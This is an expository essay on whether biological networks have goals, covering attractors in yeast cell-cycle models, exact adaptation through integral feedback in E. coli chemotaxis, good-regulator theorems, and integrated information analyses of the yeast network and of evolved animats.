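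These same four nodes store the network's memory. The kernel must contain each of them because, for each one, there is a fixed point that differs from G1 in that node alone. If an experimenter leaves that node free, the network can stay at that fixed point, however many other nodes are held. Holding all four is enough to bring every run to G1 within three steps, because Ste9 and Rum1 turn the complex off, and Slp1 and PP then turn off too.

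Marshall and colleagues fixed one node at a time and found that fixing Ste9 or Rum1 enlarges the basin of G1, whereas fixing Wee1 or Cdc25 shrinks it. Because of the network's wiring, the complex never reaches high activity when Wee1 is always on or Cdc25 is always off, so Slp1 and PP never come on again and many runs get stuck halfway through a division.

"Control kernel" means only that someone outside the network can steer it by holding these nodes fixed, not that the nodes themselves steer the rest of the network towards G1. In an undisturbed run, PP sets them during each division, and they stay unchanged until the next.

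### Did selection make the basin large?

Random networks also converge, so the size of the G1 basin means little without a comparison. Davidich and Bornholdt generated 1,000 random networks with the same thresholds and the same numbers of activating, inhibiting and self-acting links. On average, the largest basin covered about 40 per cent of the states (38 per cent in the preprint's comparison). This is about half the size of the yeast network's G1 basin, so selection could at most have enlarged a basin that random wiring already produces.

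Li and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of comparable random networks have a basin at least as large as that of budding yeast, so the yeast basin is only mildly unusual in size. The yeast network is more unusual in how much its runs converge. For each step in a run, Li and colleagues counted how many of the runs from all 2,048 states make that same step, then averaged the counts. The average was 743 for yeast and 124 for the random networks, and only 0.25 per cent of the random networks reached the yeast value. Most runs in the yeast model join the division sequence and follow it to G1.

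Selection for the order of the steps could have produced this convergence as a by-product, and Lau and colleagues investigated how much of it follows from the order alone. About $5 \times 10^{34}$ networks of eleven nodes produce the budding yeast sequence. Lau and colleagues sampled from them and rewired each sampled network at random for comparison. Among those with 34 links, the number in the yeast model, 7.5 per cent of the networks that produce the sequence have a basin as large as yeast's, against 0.7 per cent of the rewired ones. G1 has the largest basin in 95 per cent of the networks that produce the sequence. They explain this by the length of the sequence, which offers other runs many states at which to join it. (The 0.7 per cent is far below the 10 per cent that Li and colleagues found for the same basin size, so the comparison depends heavily on how one builds the random networks.)

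A large part of the reliable return to G1 may therefore be a by-product, though probably not all of it. Only 3.1 per cent of the networks that produce the sequence have runs that merge as strongly as yeast's, and the same share are as good at keeping a flipped node from affecting others at the next step. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign of further selection. The evidence is suggestive, but they compared several properties, and the yeast network does badly on some of them. When they altered single links, it kept its largest attractor in 66 per cent of cases, and about four-fifths of the comparable networks did at least as well. They suspect an evolutionary trade-off in which the network became more resistant to chance fluctuations in the proteins but less resistant to damaged wiring.

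### What the models take from outside

The network needs an outside signal to start each division. The Start node switches on because the cell has grown, and no node in the model represents growth. G1 is a resting state only because Start then switches off. If Start stayed on, SK would stay on too and cancel PP's effect on Ste9 and Rum1. The network would then leave G1 and cycle through six states indefinitely.

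Signals from outside the network can also determine where most starting states end up. Li and colleagues ran a fuller version of the budding yeast network with one checkpoint (a signal that can halt the cycle) at a time. With the cell-size checkpoint, 91 per cent of starting states ended in the state in which the cell waits to grow. With the DNA-damage checkpoint, 99.8 per cent ended in the state in which the cell waits at that checkpoint. The same wiring can therefore have different dominant end states, so calling G1 the target of the wiring alone would be misleading.

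Davidich and Bornholdt also built some of the outcome into the model. They knew the sequence in advance, and they gave SK, Slp1 and PP self-inhibiting links partly because without them the network could not make the final transition to G1. Without PP's self-inhibition, the run in the table would stop at step 9. They did not adjust the size of the basin, but their choice of links may have affected it. Lau and colleagues found that, for budding yeast, producing the sequence tends to create a large basin. If the same is true here, choosing links that reproduce the sequence would also tend to create a large basin, regardless of what evolution did.

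The attractors also depend on how the model handles ties, which occur when a node's inputs sum to zero. The fission yeast model has twelve fixed points only because four nodes can keep their values in a tie. *Majority Rules with Random Tie-Breaking in Boolean Gene Regulatory Networks* instead breaks ties at random in the budding yeast model. With two additional activating links, that version has a single attractor.

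Mutants provide an independent check. Davidich and Bornholdt's 2013 model, in which 77 per cent of states end in G1, covers 32 mutant strains that lack certain proteins or have altered amounts of them. In 31 of the strains, the model ends in G1 exactly when the real yeast survives. The exception is a strain with too little Wee1 and too much Cdc25, which dies although the model largely predicts G1. The model also doesn't distinguish two other lethal double mutants from a harmless single one. The results are still good evidence that ending in G1 corresponds to something that matters to living yeast, rather than being just the modellers' label for the largest basin.

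The nodes in these models all change at the same moment, but real proteins do not. Fixed points remain whatever the order of updating, because no node is due to change. Cycles can disappear when the order changes. Demongeot and colleagues describe a model of the genes that control flowering in thale cress, a small plant. The model has six fixed points and seven cycles, and all seven cycles disappear if the genes update one after another.

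The basins can also change with the timing of updates, so the reliable return to G1 partly depends on timing. In step 9 of the fission yeast model, PP resets four nodes at once. If the nodes changed one at a time, PP could turn on Ste9 and then go off before resetting the other three, and the network would get stuck with only Ste9 and Cdc25 on. Budding yeast seems well protected against this. *Superstability of the yeast cell cycle dynamics* describes a version of the budding yeast model in which proteins take varying times to switch on and decay, and the sequence still holds. One reason is that every node keeps its value for at least three steps, which gives slower proteins time to catch up. In the fission yeast model, PP is on for only two steps, so the finding may not apply there.

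### Do other biological networks converge like this?

*The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks* covers 49 published models of biological networks and reports that the size of the control kernel, the set of nodes one has to hold fixed, grows only with the logarithm of the number of attractors. This makes sense if those nodes mainly serve to distinguish the attractors, since $r$ on-off nodes can distinguish at most $2^r$ of them. The fission yeast model fits this pattern. It has twelve fixed points and needs four nodes, because three could distinguish only eight.

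That result concerns how easily someone outside a network can force it into a chosen state, and a network can be easy to force without having one dominant basin. Li and colleagues mention that they found similar robustness in another budding yeast network, which controls the life cycle, and suggest that it may be common in regulatory networks. Kauffman's idea that cell types are attractors gives a reason to expect something different in networks that control development. If he is right, the same genes must be able to settle into many different states, and a network that almost always ended in one of them could not produce the many cell types an animal needs.

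## How can feedback hold a variable at a value that nothing stores?

The yeast model often recovers from a brief error, but if the Start signal stays on, the network leaves G1 for good. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can adjust to a lasting change. When food becomes more plentiful, a signal inside the cell drops and then climbs back to its old level, even though the extra food is still there. Biologists call this *adaptation*, as when eyes adapt to a dim room. The level to which the signal returns is its *set point*, the value at which feedback holds a variable, whether or not anything stores that value.

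### How a bacterium swims towards food

*E. coli* swims in runs of about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random direction. As *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains, the cell is too small to measure a difference in food concentration between its two ends, so it measures how the concentration changes as it swims. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often and so swims for longer in that direction.

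Receptors on the cell's surface control the tumbling. Each receptor complex switches between an active and an inactive form, and the active form sends a chemical signal that makes the motors interrupt the run. Food molecules that bind to a receptor make it less likely to be active, so the cell tumbles less when food increases.

Without a slower process to correct it, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly ever tumble and would not respond to a further rise in food. In that process, an enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. When food rises and activity falls, CheB removes fewer tags while CheR keeps adding them. The tags accumulate until activity returns to its earlier level. This works over about five orders of magnitude of food concentration.

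The size of the correction is harder to explain than its direction, because the extra tags have to cancel the effect of the extra food exactly, at every food level. In earlier models, this happened only if the reaction rates were finely tuned. *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (Barkai and Leibler, 1997) showed that no fine-tuning is necessary if CheB acts only on active receptors and CheR works at a constant rate.

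### Two rates and one steady activity

Let $A$ be the receptors' activity, $m$ their level of methylation (how many tags they carry) and $L$ the level of food, all in arbitrary units. In the simplest version, CheR adds tags at a constant rate $V$ and CheB removes them at a rate proportional to activity, $kA$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = V - kA$$

Methylation stops changing only when $kA = V$, so the only steady activity is $V/k$. The food level $L$ does not appear in this result.

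To follow the return step by step, suppose that activity depends on tags and food as $A = m - L$, with $V = 0.2$ and $k = 1$, and that the food level jumps from 0 to 0.1.

| Moment | Food $L$ | Methylation $m$ | Activity $A = m - L$ | Rate of change of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Just after it | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Halfway back | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
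| Settled | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

Activity is back at 0.2, but methylation has risen by 0.1, the same amount as the food. If $V$ doubles, the set point moves to 0.4, and activity returns to that value after every change in food.

Negative feedback alone is not enough for an exact return. Suppose CheB also removed some tags regardless of activity, so that $dm/dt = V - kA - cm$, with $c = 1$. Activity would start at 0.1, drop to 0 when the food level jumped, and recover only to 0.05, because the rate of change of $m$ would now depend on $m$ as well as on activity.

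Engineers call the exact version *integral feedback*. We can rewrite the equation as $dm/dt = k(V/k - A)$, so methylation $m$ changes in proportion to the gap between activity and its set point. Methylation is a running total, or integral, of all past gaps. This total keeps its value when the gap reaches zero, so the correction stays in place. If the correction depended only on the present gap, it would vanish when the gap closed, and the food would push activity down again.

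In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that integral feedback is built into the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model. They also argued that any system needs some form of integral feedback to keep adapting perfectly when its parameters change.

### Exact adaptation, variable set point

Barkai and Leibler used a more realistic removal rate, which levels off when CheB has as many active receptors as it can handle. The steady activity is then

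$$A_{st} = K_b\,\frac{V_R}{V_B - V_R}$$

where $V_R$ and $V_B$ are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and $K_b$ is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. When $V_R$ is much smaller than $V_B$, this is nearly the same as $V/k$. If $V_R$ were larger than $V_B$, there would be no steady activity, because CheB could never keep up.

They also simulated a fuller model of the network and altered its parameters at random. When they raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80 per cent of the altered models still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. The time the models took to adapt varied a great deal. So did their steady activity, as expected from the formula.

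In 1999 Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this in living cells. They engineered bacteria whose CheR levels they could control, then measured how often the cells tumbled before and after adding a saturating dose of attractant. The following values come from the digitised data in *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*.

| CheR (normal level = 1) | Steady tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt | Precision (1 = exact) |
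|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.19 | 22.0 | 1.13 |
| 0.79 | 0.35 | 13.0 | 1.16 |
| 1.20 | 0.40 | 9.0 | 0.82 |
| 2.23 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 3.26 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| 4.50 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 5.74 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

Precision scatters around 1 with no clear trend, while the steady tumbling rate more than triples and the adaptation time falls by a factor of about 22. The chapter gives the range of CheR as about 100-fold, but the plotted cells that adapted span only about 15-fold. Cells with no CheR did not tumble, which fits the simple model because $V = 0$ gives a set point of zero.

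The simple model also roughly explains the adaptation times. A saturating dose shuts down receptor activity, so CheB removes almost no methyl groups and methylation rises at the rate $V$. Doubling CheR should therefore halve the adaptation time, and it does over most of the range. The tumbling rate fits less well, because it rises much less than CheR does. However, tumbling measures receptor activity only indirectly, and the motors need not respond in proportion to that activity.

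Adaptation has limits even in normal cells. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* that it becomes less exact as the concentration of attractant rises, probably because each receptor has only four or five sites for tags and the sites fill up. In the simple model, if $m$ could not exceed 1, activity could not return to 0.2 when $L$ was above 0.8. The high precision often reported for the amino acid aspartate was an exception among the attractants they tested.

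Adaptation to two other amino acids, serine and cysteine, also becomes less precise at about the concentrations that begin to slow the cell's growth. Neumann and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured this imprecision because it keeps bacteria from gathering where these substances are harmful. If so, returning to the set point does not always benefit the cell. Wright's plankton are another example of the difference between reaching a target state and benefiting from it.

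### Does good regulation require a model?

The derivation includes no stored value, but an old argument from cybernetics suggests that the cell must contain some kind of representation. Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a brain that regulates successfully must model its environment. If regulation always requires an internal model, the bacterium has one too, and its goal may be stored there.

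In Conant and Ashby's setting, an outcome depends on both a system and a regulator. They measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best possible regulators responds to each event in the system with one definite action. This function from events to actions is what they meant by a model.

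To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore mix responses to an event only if they all lead to the same outcome, in which case it could always use just one of them.

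This is much weaker than the title. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though they called these unnecessarily complex. The function can also map every event to the same action, so a device that always does the same thing may count as a model. Finally, entropy measures only how constant the outcome is, so a heating system that held a house at exactly 45 degrees would get a perfect score.

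They also had a low opinion of regulation by error, the kind that bacteria use. Their example was a cow in a cold wind, whose skin sensors detect the cold and trigger extra heat before its blood cools. A purely error-controlled system would have to wait for the blood temperature to drop, so it could never keep that temperature perfectly constant. That criticism is fair if constancy is the only goal, but a bacterium needs the error. The temporary drop in activity keeps it swimming towards food, and a cell whose activity never changed could not follow a gradient.

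### The internal model principle

Control theory offers a stronger result, the *internal model principle*. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved a version of it in the mid-1970s. *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2002) summarises their theorem, which applies to linear systems made up of a controller and a plant (the thing it controls). If the controller still drives the error to zero when the plant changes in arbitrary ways, it must contain a part that can generate the disturbances the controller cancels.

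Some such condition on robustness is necessary, because a system whose output is always zero "adapts" to everything and contains no model of anything. Sontag replaced this condition with one that suits cells better, which requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the input. With some further technical assumptions, this version covers nonlinear systems and does not require dividing the cell into controller and plant.

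In the simple model of the bacterium, the disturbance is a constant level of food, and methylation is the part that can generate it. When activity is at its set point, $dm/dt$ is zero, so $m$ stays at whatever level it has reached and can therefore generate any constant signal. Sontag finds the same structure in a published model of *E. coli*, where one quantity adds up the error over time.

The principle also helps explain when adaptation fails. A mechanism that models constant food cannot fully cancel a steady rise. If food rises at 0.05 per unit of time, as it might for a cell swimming up a gradient, activity settles at 0.15, because methylation must keep rising to match the food and rises only while activity is below 0.2. This helps the bacterium, which tumbles less than usual for as long as conditions improve.

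Control theorists have extended the internal model principle to more abstract systems, but Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, find some of the assumptions hard to justify. One is that a controller stops responding to the plant once it has reached its target. This fails if there is noise and the target allows a margin of error, because the controller must keep reacting to stay within the margin. Another is that the state of the environment determines the state of everything else. Without the second assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but not that it models the environment alone.

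Baltieri and colleagues define one system as a model of another if a map takes every state of the modelled system to a state of the model, covers all the model's states, and respects the dynamics. For systems without inputs, this last condition means that running the modelled system for a step and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then running the model for a step. They stress that the map is part of a designer's or theorist's description and need not correspond to any mechanism that uses a model inside the controller.

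### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In a second paper, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the same four researchers (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) start from a *good set*, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. An agent is a good regulator if the pair can start in some combination and never leave the good set. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses and always imply success.

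Each state of the agent corresponds to a simple belief, which is a set of states the environment might be in. In the bacterial example, suppose that the food level is constant and that success means activity is within 0.05 of 0.2. If methylation is 0.3, success requires a food level between 0.05 and 0.15, and an observer can treat that range as what the cell "believes". If methylation is 0.4, the range is 0.15 to 0.25.

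The theorem covers every good regulator, including things that nobody would credit with beliefs. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. One can interpret it as believing that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but this belief never changes, so the model is trivial. A detective, at the other extreme, rules out suspects as clues come in. The bacterium lies between them, since the beliefs one can attribute to it at least vary with the food.

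The observer also chooses the good set. Virgo and colleagues do not expect it to be a physical property of the system, and another observer could choose a different one for the same cell. Someone has to assume a goal before applying their theorem, so the theorem can't show that the bacterium has the goal of keeping activity near 0.2.

A more basic problem with using any of these theorems to find a stored goal is that they concern models of the regulated system, the disturbance or the environment. A model of the food level does not describe the desired activity. The bacterium does record the food level, because settled methylation equals $L + V/k$ and so rises and falls with $L$. But the cell could do this without any separate record of $V/k$.

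### Is $V/k$ a stored goal?

The best candidate for a stored goal is the amount of CheR, which determines $V$. Barkai and Leibler point out that a cell could change its steady activity over the long term by making more or less of this enzyme, and still adapt. They also describe activity as "continuously compared" to a reference value, and the equation $dm/dt = k(V/k - A)$ has the same form as the equation for a controller that stores $V/k$ and subtracts the current activity from it.

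But rewriting the equation does not add a part to the cell. CheR adds tags at the same rate whatever the activity is, and CheB removes them only from active receptors. The two rates balance when activity is $V/k$, much as the water in a leaking bucket under a running tap settles at the depth where outflow equals inflow. The amount of CheR doesn't specify the set point by itself, because the set point also depends on $k$. With $V = 0.2$, the set point is 0.2 if $k$ is 1 and 0.1 if $k$ is 2.

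This last argument is not decisive, because a thermostat's dial position also corresponds to a temperature only if the rest of the device is calibrated correctly. The more important difference is that a thermostat has a separate setting that someone adjusts to get the temperature they want. If biologists found a process in the cell that adjusted the amount of CheR to produce a particular tumbling rate, there would be a good case for calling that amount a stored set point.

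The exact set point in a given cell seems to result from two rates, and nothing in the mechanism uses it as a reference. Genetically identical bacteria differ considerably in how often they tumble in steady conditions, though each cell still returns to its own rate. Barkai and Leibler explain the differences by chance variation in the small number of CheR molecules per cell. Natural selection may well have favoured enzyme levels that keep the signal within the range to which the motors respond, so the set point is probably not a complete accident.

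## What does causal analysis show that the dynamics do not?

Davidich and Bornholdt chose which proteins to include in the yeast network, and other modellers could have chosen differently. But if a network can have a goal of its own, there should be some fact about which parts belong to it. A list of which state follows which can't supply that fact, because one can make such a list for any collection of parts, even half a yeast cell and a nearby stone. The list also doesn't show which parts act jointly, and *Causal Composition* points out that one can predict a system's dynamics without knowing this.

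Integrated information theory offers a way to look for both. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004 as a theory of consciousness. Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi, used its mathematics to search for borders inside the fission yeast network. The calculation doesn't depend on whether yeast is conscious.

### How parts constrain the past and the future

Causal analysis relies on interventions, in which researchers put the system into each of its possible states and record what happens next. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* explains that a system left to itself may never enter some of its states, so observation alone can fail to reveal part of its wiring.

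A network of two parts, X and Y, is enough to show the calculation. X turns on if both parts were on one step earlier (an AND gate), and Y turns on if at least one of them was (an OR gate). Suppose X is off now, and treat the four possible previous states as equally likely beforehand. Three of them, 00, 01 and 10, leave X off, while 11 turns it on. Since X is off, the previous state can't have been 11, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/3. The present state of X also constrains the future, since X will certainly be off at the next step.

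To test whether X constrains the past of both parts jointly, we replace the connection between X's present and Y's past with random noise. X being off now still raises the probability that X was off before to 2/3, but the probability that Y was off returns to 1/2.

| Previous state XY | Probability given that X is off | Probability after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
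| 10 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 11 | 0 | 1/6 |

The cut moves 1/6 of the probability from state 10 to state 11. These states differ in one part, so the loss is 1/6. The loss under the least damaging cut is the *integrated information* φ ("small phi"). A full calculation repeats this for the future and takes the smaller of the two results. If φ is above zero, the part or set of parts counts as a *mechanism*.

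Capital Φ applies the same idea to the system as a whole. Let $C$ be the list of all its mechanisms, with the constraints they impose and their φ values. One cuts the links that run from one group of parts to the rest, works out the list again and measures how much it has changed:

$$\Phi = \min_{\text{cut}} D(C, C^{\text{cut}})$$

$D$ is the distance between the two lists, and the minimum selects the cut that makes this distance smallest. Each cut removes links in one direction only. If some group of parts receives nothing from the rest, cutting the links into that group changes nothing, and Φ is zero. Feedback is therefore necessary for Φ to be above zero, but not sufficient.

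*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) compares the AND/OR pair with a pair in which X copies its own previous value and Y is still an OR gate.

| State XY | Next state, AND/OR pair | Next state, COPY/OR pair |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

The AND/OR pair and the second pair each have three fixed points and a fourth state that leads to one of them, so their dynamics are identical apart from the names of the states. But in the second pair Y never affects X, so Φ = 0, while Hanson and Walker report that the AND/OR pair has Φ above zero in every state.

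### Why a maximum might mark a border

When several overlapping sets of parts have integrated information above zero, the theory selects the set with the most. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three units. One unit alone scores 0.06, the same unit together with a second scores 0.17, and all three score 0.13, so the border runs around the pair. The score reflects the cut that makes the least difference to the set, so adding a weakly attached part can lower it.

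They defend the rule with the principle that "what exists is what exists the most", and deny that overlapping sets with lower scores exist as entities. Cerullo had already objected in *The Problem with Phi* (2015) that the theory gave no justification for excluding such sets. The later principle arguably restates the exclusion more than it justifies it.

Marshall and colleagues were less strict. They looked for *local maxima of cause-effect power*, which are sets with a higher Φ than the slightly larger or smaller sets that overlap them. They treated several nested sets as informative at once.

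### The yeast network at rest and during division

In the nine-node yeast model, SK acts on other nodes but none of them acts on SK, so SK cannot belong to an integrated set. The remaining eight nodes form 255 possible sets. With the network at rest in G1, Marshall and colleagues found that 49 of these sets are mechanisms: eight single nodes and 41 larger sets. The larger sets are weaker on average, with a φ of 0.05 against 0.21 for single nodes. One of the stronger larger sets consists of the complex and PP, which together constrain what Ste9 and Rum1 do next in a way that the two nodes separately do not (φ = 0.15).

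An experimenter can force every run into G1 by holding the four nodes of the control kernel fixed, but these nodes do not together form a mechanism, because their joint φ is zero. They mostly receive influence. Of the 49 mechanisms, 42 constrain the next state of at least one node in the kernel, while only 30 constrain the next state of at least one node outside it. This supports the earlier caution that the kernel doesn't steer the rest of the network.

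Marshall and colleagues found a better candidate for internal control in three nodes: the complex, Ste9 and Rum1. These are the nodes that each enlarge the basin of G1 when held at their resting values. Together they form a mechanism with a φ of 0.15, and they make the kernel most likely to be in its G1 state next, with Ste9, Rum1 and Wee1 on and Cdc25 off. Marshall and colleagues call this self-regulation.

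The wiring helps explain this push towards G1. With the complex off, nothing turns Wee1 off or Cdc25 on. PP can still reset both to their G1 values, and when PP is off, they keep the values they had. The calculation treats PP as equally likely to be on or off, so G1 values are the more likely outcome.

Of all the possible sets, only five have Φ above zero, and three of these are local maxima.

| Nodes in the set | Φ at rest |
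|---|---|
| All eight nodes other than SK | 0.431 |
| Complex, Ste9, Rum1 | 0.090 |
| Complex, high activity, Ste9, Rum1, Wee1, Cdc25 | 0.001 |

The eight-node set has the highest value, so it alone would count as an entity under the 2022 rule. The six-node set is barely integrated and qualifies only because its neighbours score even lower.

Φ depends on the state as well as the wiring, so Marshall and colleagues repeated the analysis for all nine states of the model's division sequence. Φ is undefined in the second state, where only Wee1 is on, because no state of the eight nodes could have produced it without SK. In each of the other eight states, the eight-node set is a local maximum of Φ. The number of mechanisms made of several nodes varies from 10 in the first state to 111 in the fourth, when the complex has just turned on Cdc25. Outside this sequence, the eight-node set is not always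 a local maximum. When only SK is on, the only local maximum is a set of six nodes that excludes Rum1 and Wee1.

### Convergence without unity, and unity without convergence

The backbone, the smallest set of links that still produces the division sequence, passes through the same states as the full network and stops in G1, but its Φ is zero. Rum1 and Wee1 have lost all their outgoing links, so cutting them off from the nodes they used to affect changes nothing. The other six nodes form a local maximum in only three of the eight states, and none of their mechanisms includes more than one node. A network can therefore carry out the cell cycle without being one causal unit.

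This comparison doesn't quite separate unity from robust convergence, because the backbone also lacks the links that make the full network robust. A change to the earlier three-part network shows that a system can return reliably after disturbance without unity. If A inhibits itself and C no longer acts on A, all eight states still end in 000. But no other part now acts on A, so the Φ of the whole is zero.

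The Krohn–Rhodes theorem supports the same conclusion. Hanson and Walker explain that, for every finite deterministic system, the theorem guarantees another that behaves the same way but in which influence runs only from earlier parts to later ones. The second system may need more states, but its Φ is zero, so no pattern of convergence, however robust, requires Φ to be above zero.

A network can also be unified without converging. The AND/OR pair has Φ above zero but three fixed points, and its largest basin contains only half of its states. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more extreme case, a grid of logic gates that are all inactive. Its Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even though nothing in the grid ever changes. It would be strange to say that such a grid has a goal.

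Integration also doesn't seem to be unique to networks that evolved to perform a function. Walker and colleagues used an older version of φ to compare the yeast network with two collections of random networks. Contrary to their expectations, average φ did not differ significantly, and the states of the division sequence did not stand out from other states that lead to G1. Marshall and colleagues used a different measure, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they compared the yeast network only with its own backbone, so their result doesn't show how many random networks would also form a stable whole.

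### Two animats with the same score

Causal unity might still matter to whether a state is a system's own goal, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence. Albantakis (2017) argues that it does in *A Tale of Two Animats*. Albantakis, who also co-authored the yeast study, evolved simulated creatures called animats in a world where blocks fall one at a time. An animat detects blocks above it and can move left or right. It has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain starts with no connections and has at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, each of which is either on or off.

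Albantakis let 50 separate populations evolve for 60,000 generations. Thirteen ended with animats that never made a mistake. In six of these, the brain had feedback connections; in the other seven, signals ran only from sensors towards motors. Albantakis compares one brain of each kind. In the brain with feedback, two inner elements act on each other and form a small set with Φ above zero. The brain without feedback has Φ = 0, and Albantakis describes it as a cascade of switches around which any border would be arbitrary.

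An observer who said that either animat tries to catch small blocks would predict its behaviour perfectly, but Albantakis replies that this goal comes from the selection rule, which the experimenter wrote. Finding information in the brain about the blocks would not make the goal the animat's own, because a researcher has to decide in advance which features of the world to look for. Something can matter to the animat only if it makes a difference within the animat, and there must be a single thing for it to matter to. Only the brain with feedback contains such a thing. Albantakis concludes that finding out whether goals mean anything to a system requires asking what the system is as well as what it does.

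The first half of this argument is consistent with Okasha's criticism of Nagel, that behaviour is evidence of a goal but doesn't define it. The step from unity to meaning is much weaker. A system whose parts constrain one another affects itself causally, but it doesn't follow that anything matters to it. In integrated information theory, the missing step is the claim that an experience is identical to the causal structure of a maximally integrated set. Someone who rejects that claim can accept every number in the analysis and still deny that either animat has goals.

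The argument also leaves out feedback through the environment. When the animat without internal feedback moves, it changes what its sensors detect, which affects its next move. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have recognised this as the way a torpedo steers. The calculation of Φ holds everything outside the chosen set fixed, so it does not count this loop. If having goals requires causal unity inside the controller, some standard examples of goal-directed machines may not have goals.

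Albantakis claims only that unity is necessary. The brain with feedback has at most three mechanisms, and Albantakis thinks a system would need an enormous number of them to have goals of its own. By that standard, the yeast network's 49 are probably far too few. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, also treats unity as only part of what is needed. For Farnsworth, an autonomous agent must be organisationally closed, meaning roughly that its processes sustain one another, and must also embody an objective that gives it a goal.

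Causal unity can't determine which state is a goal. At best, it could help to determine whose goal it is. The yeast network forms a whole in all eight states for which Φ is defined, and it has 119 mechanisms in the middle of division compared with 49 at rest. Neither result identifies G1 as the network's goal.

### How firm are the yeast figures?

The causal borders found in the model may not hold in a real cell. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the model covers a small part of a yeast cell and leaves out the membrane. They suggest that a fuller analysis might place the membrane inside the cell's causal border, or might show that it only provides favourable conditions from outside. Adding growth to the model could also move the border. Division makes cells smaller, and size affects the start of the next division, so a model with growth could contain a loop through SK that the present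 one lacks.

Under the strict rule, a larger model could remove the network from the list of entities, because only the whole cell would count if it scored higher than the network. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* states that, on the theory's assumptions, a system without the maximal score does not "truly exist". Whether the yeast network could have its own goals would then depend on what surrounds it. Barrett and colleagues report the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's objection that this dependence conflicts with the theory's claim that experience is intrinsic. They reply that "intrinsic" may only mean independent of an outside observer's point of view, which is compatible with being affected by outside matter.

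The figures are also approximate. To save computing time, Marshall and colleagues used a software setting that tries only cuts separating the inputs or outputs of a single node. Φ is the smallest loss over all cuts, so leaving some out can raise the result but never lower it, which makes 0.431 and 0.001 upper limits. The shortcut makes no difference for the set of three nodes, because dividing three nodes into two groups always leaves one on its own.

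But ties cause a worse problem for that set. In the AND/OR pair, X's present state constrains X's past, Y's past, and the two pasts together, and φ is 1/6 in all three cases. The 2014 version of the theory, which the yeast study used, requires choosing one of the three to calculate Φ, but it has no rule that always determines which. Hanson and Walker (2023) show in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* that this choice can change Φ. In a simplified calculation with X as the only mechanism, choosing the two pasts together gives 5/36, while choosing X's past alone gives 5/72.

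When Hanson and Walker followed up every tie, they found 83 equally valid values of Φ for the AND/OR pair, including zero. For the three-node yeast set they found 244, ranging from 0.00 to 0.83. Marshall and colleagues had published only one of these, the 0.09 that their software returned. Because the range includes zero, the theory's own definition doesn't determine whether this set is integrated. The sets of six and eight nodes were too large to test, but Hanson and Walker, one of whom had co-authored the yeast study, expect the same result for them. Only one of the ten published systems they examined had a unique value.

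The result also depends on which parts are treated as the basic elements. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* describes a logic circuit in which Φ has local maxima at three levels of detail: 0.453 for the smallest elements, 0.080 when they are grouped into AND and OR gates, and 2.333 for still larger units. The study applies the same method to the yeast model. A border found at the level of single proteins may therefore differ from the one found by applying the theory at all levels.

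Since then, Albantakis and colleagues have adopted a new measure of the difference a cut makes and split the old Φ into two quantities. One, $\varphi_s$, measures how irreducible a set is and determines the border. The other, still called Φ, adds up the φ values of everything in the set's causal structure and is meant to measure the amount of consciousness. The 2017 value of 0.431 is neither of these. The finding that the backbone lacks unity is much more secure than any of the positive values, because it follows from missing links and doesn't depend on how one measures distance or resolves ties.

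### Does Φ track anything beyond wiring?

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) make a more fundamental criticism, which would apply even if Φ had a unique value. They start from the premise that the evidence for consciousness consists of reports and other behaviour. A network without feedback can match the responses of any network with feedback to any desired accuracy, though it often needs many more neurons, so no behavioural experiment can tell the two apart. Brain activity can't decide between them either, because how it relates to consciousness is what is in question. Integrated information theory is therefore false if the network without feedback is conscious, and untestable if the theory's defenders insist that the network isn't.

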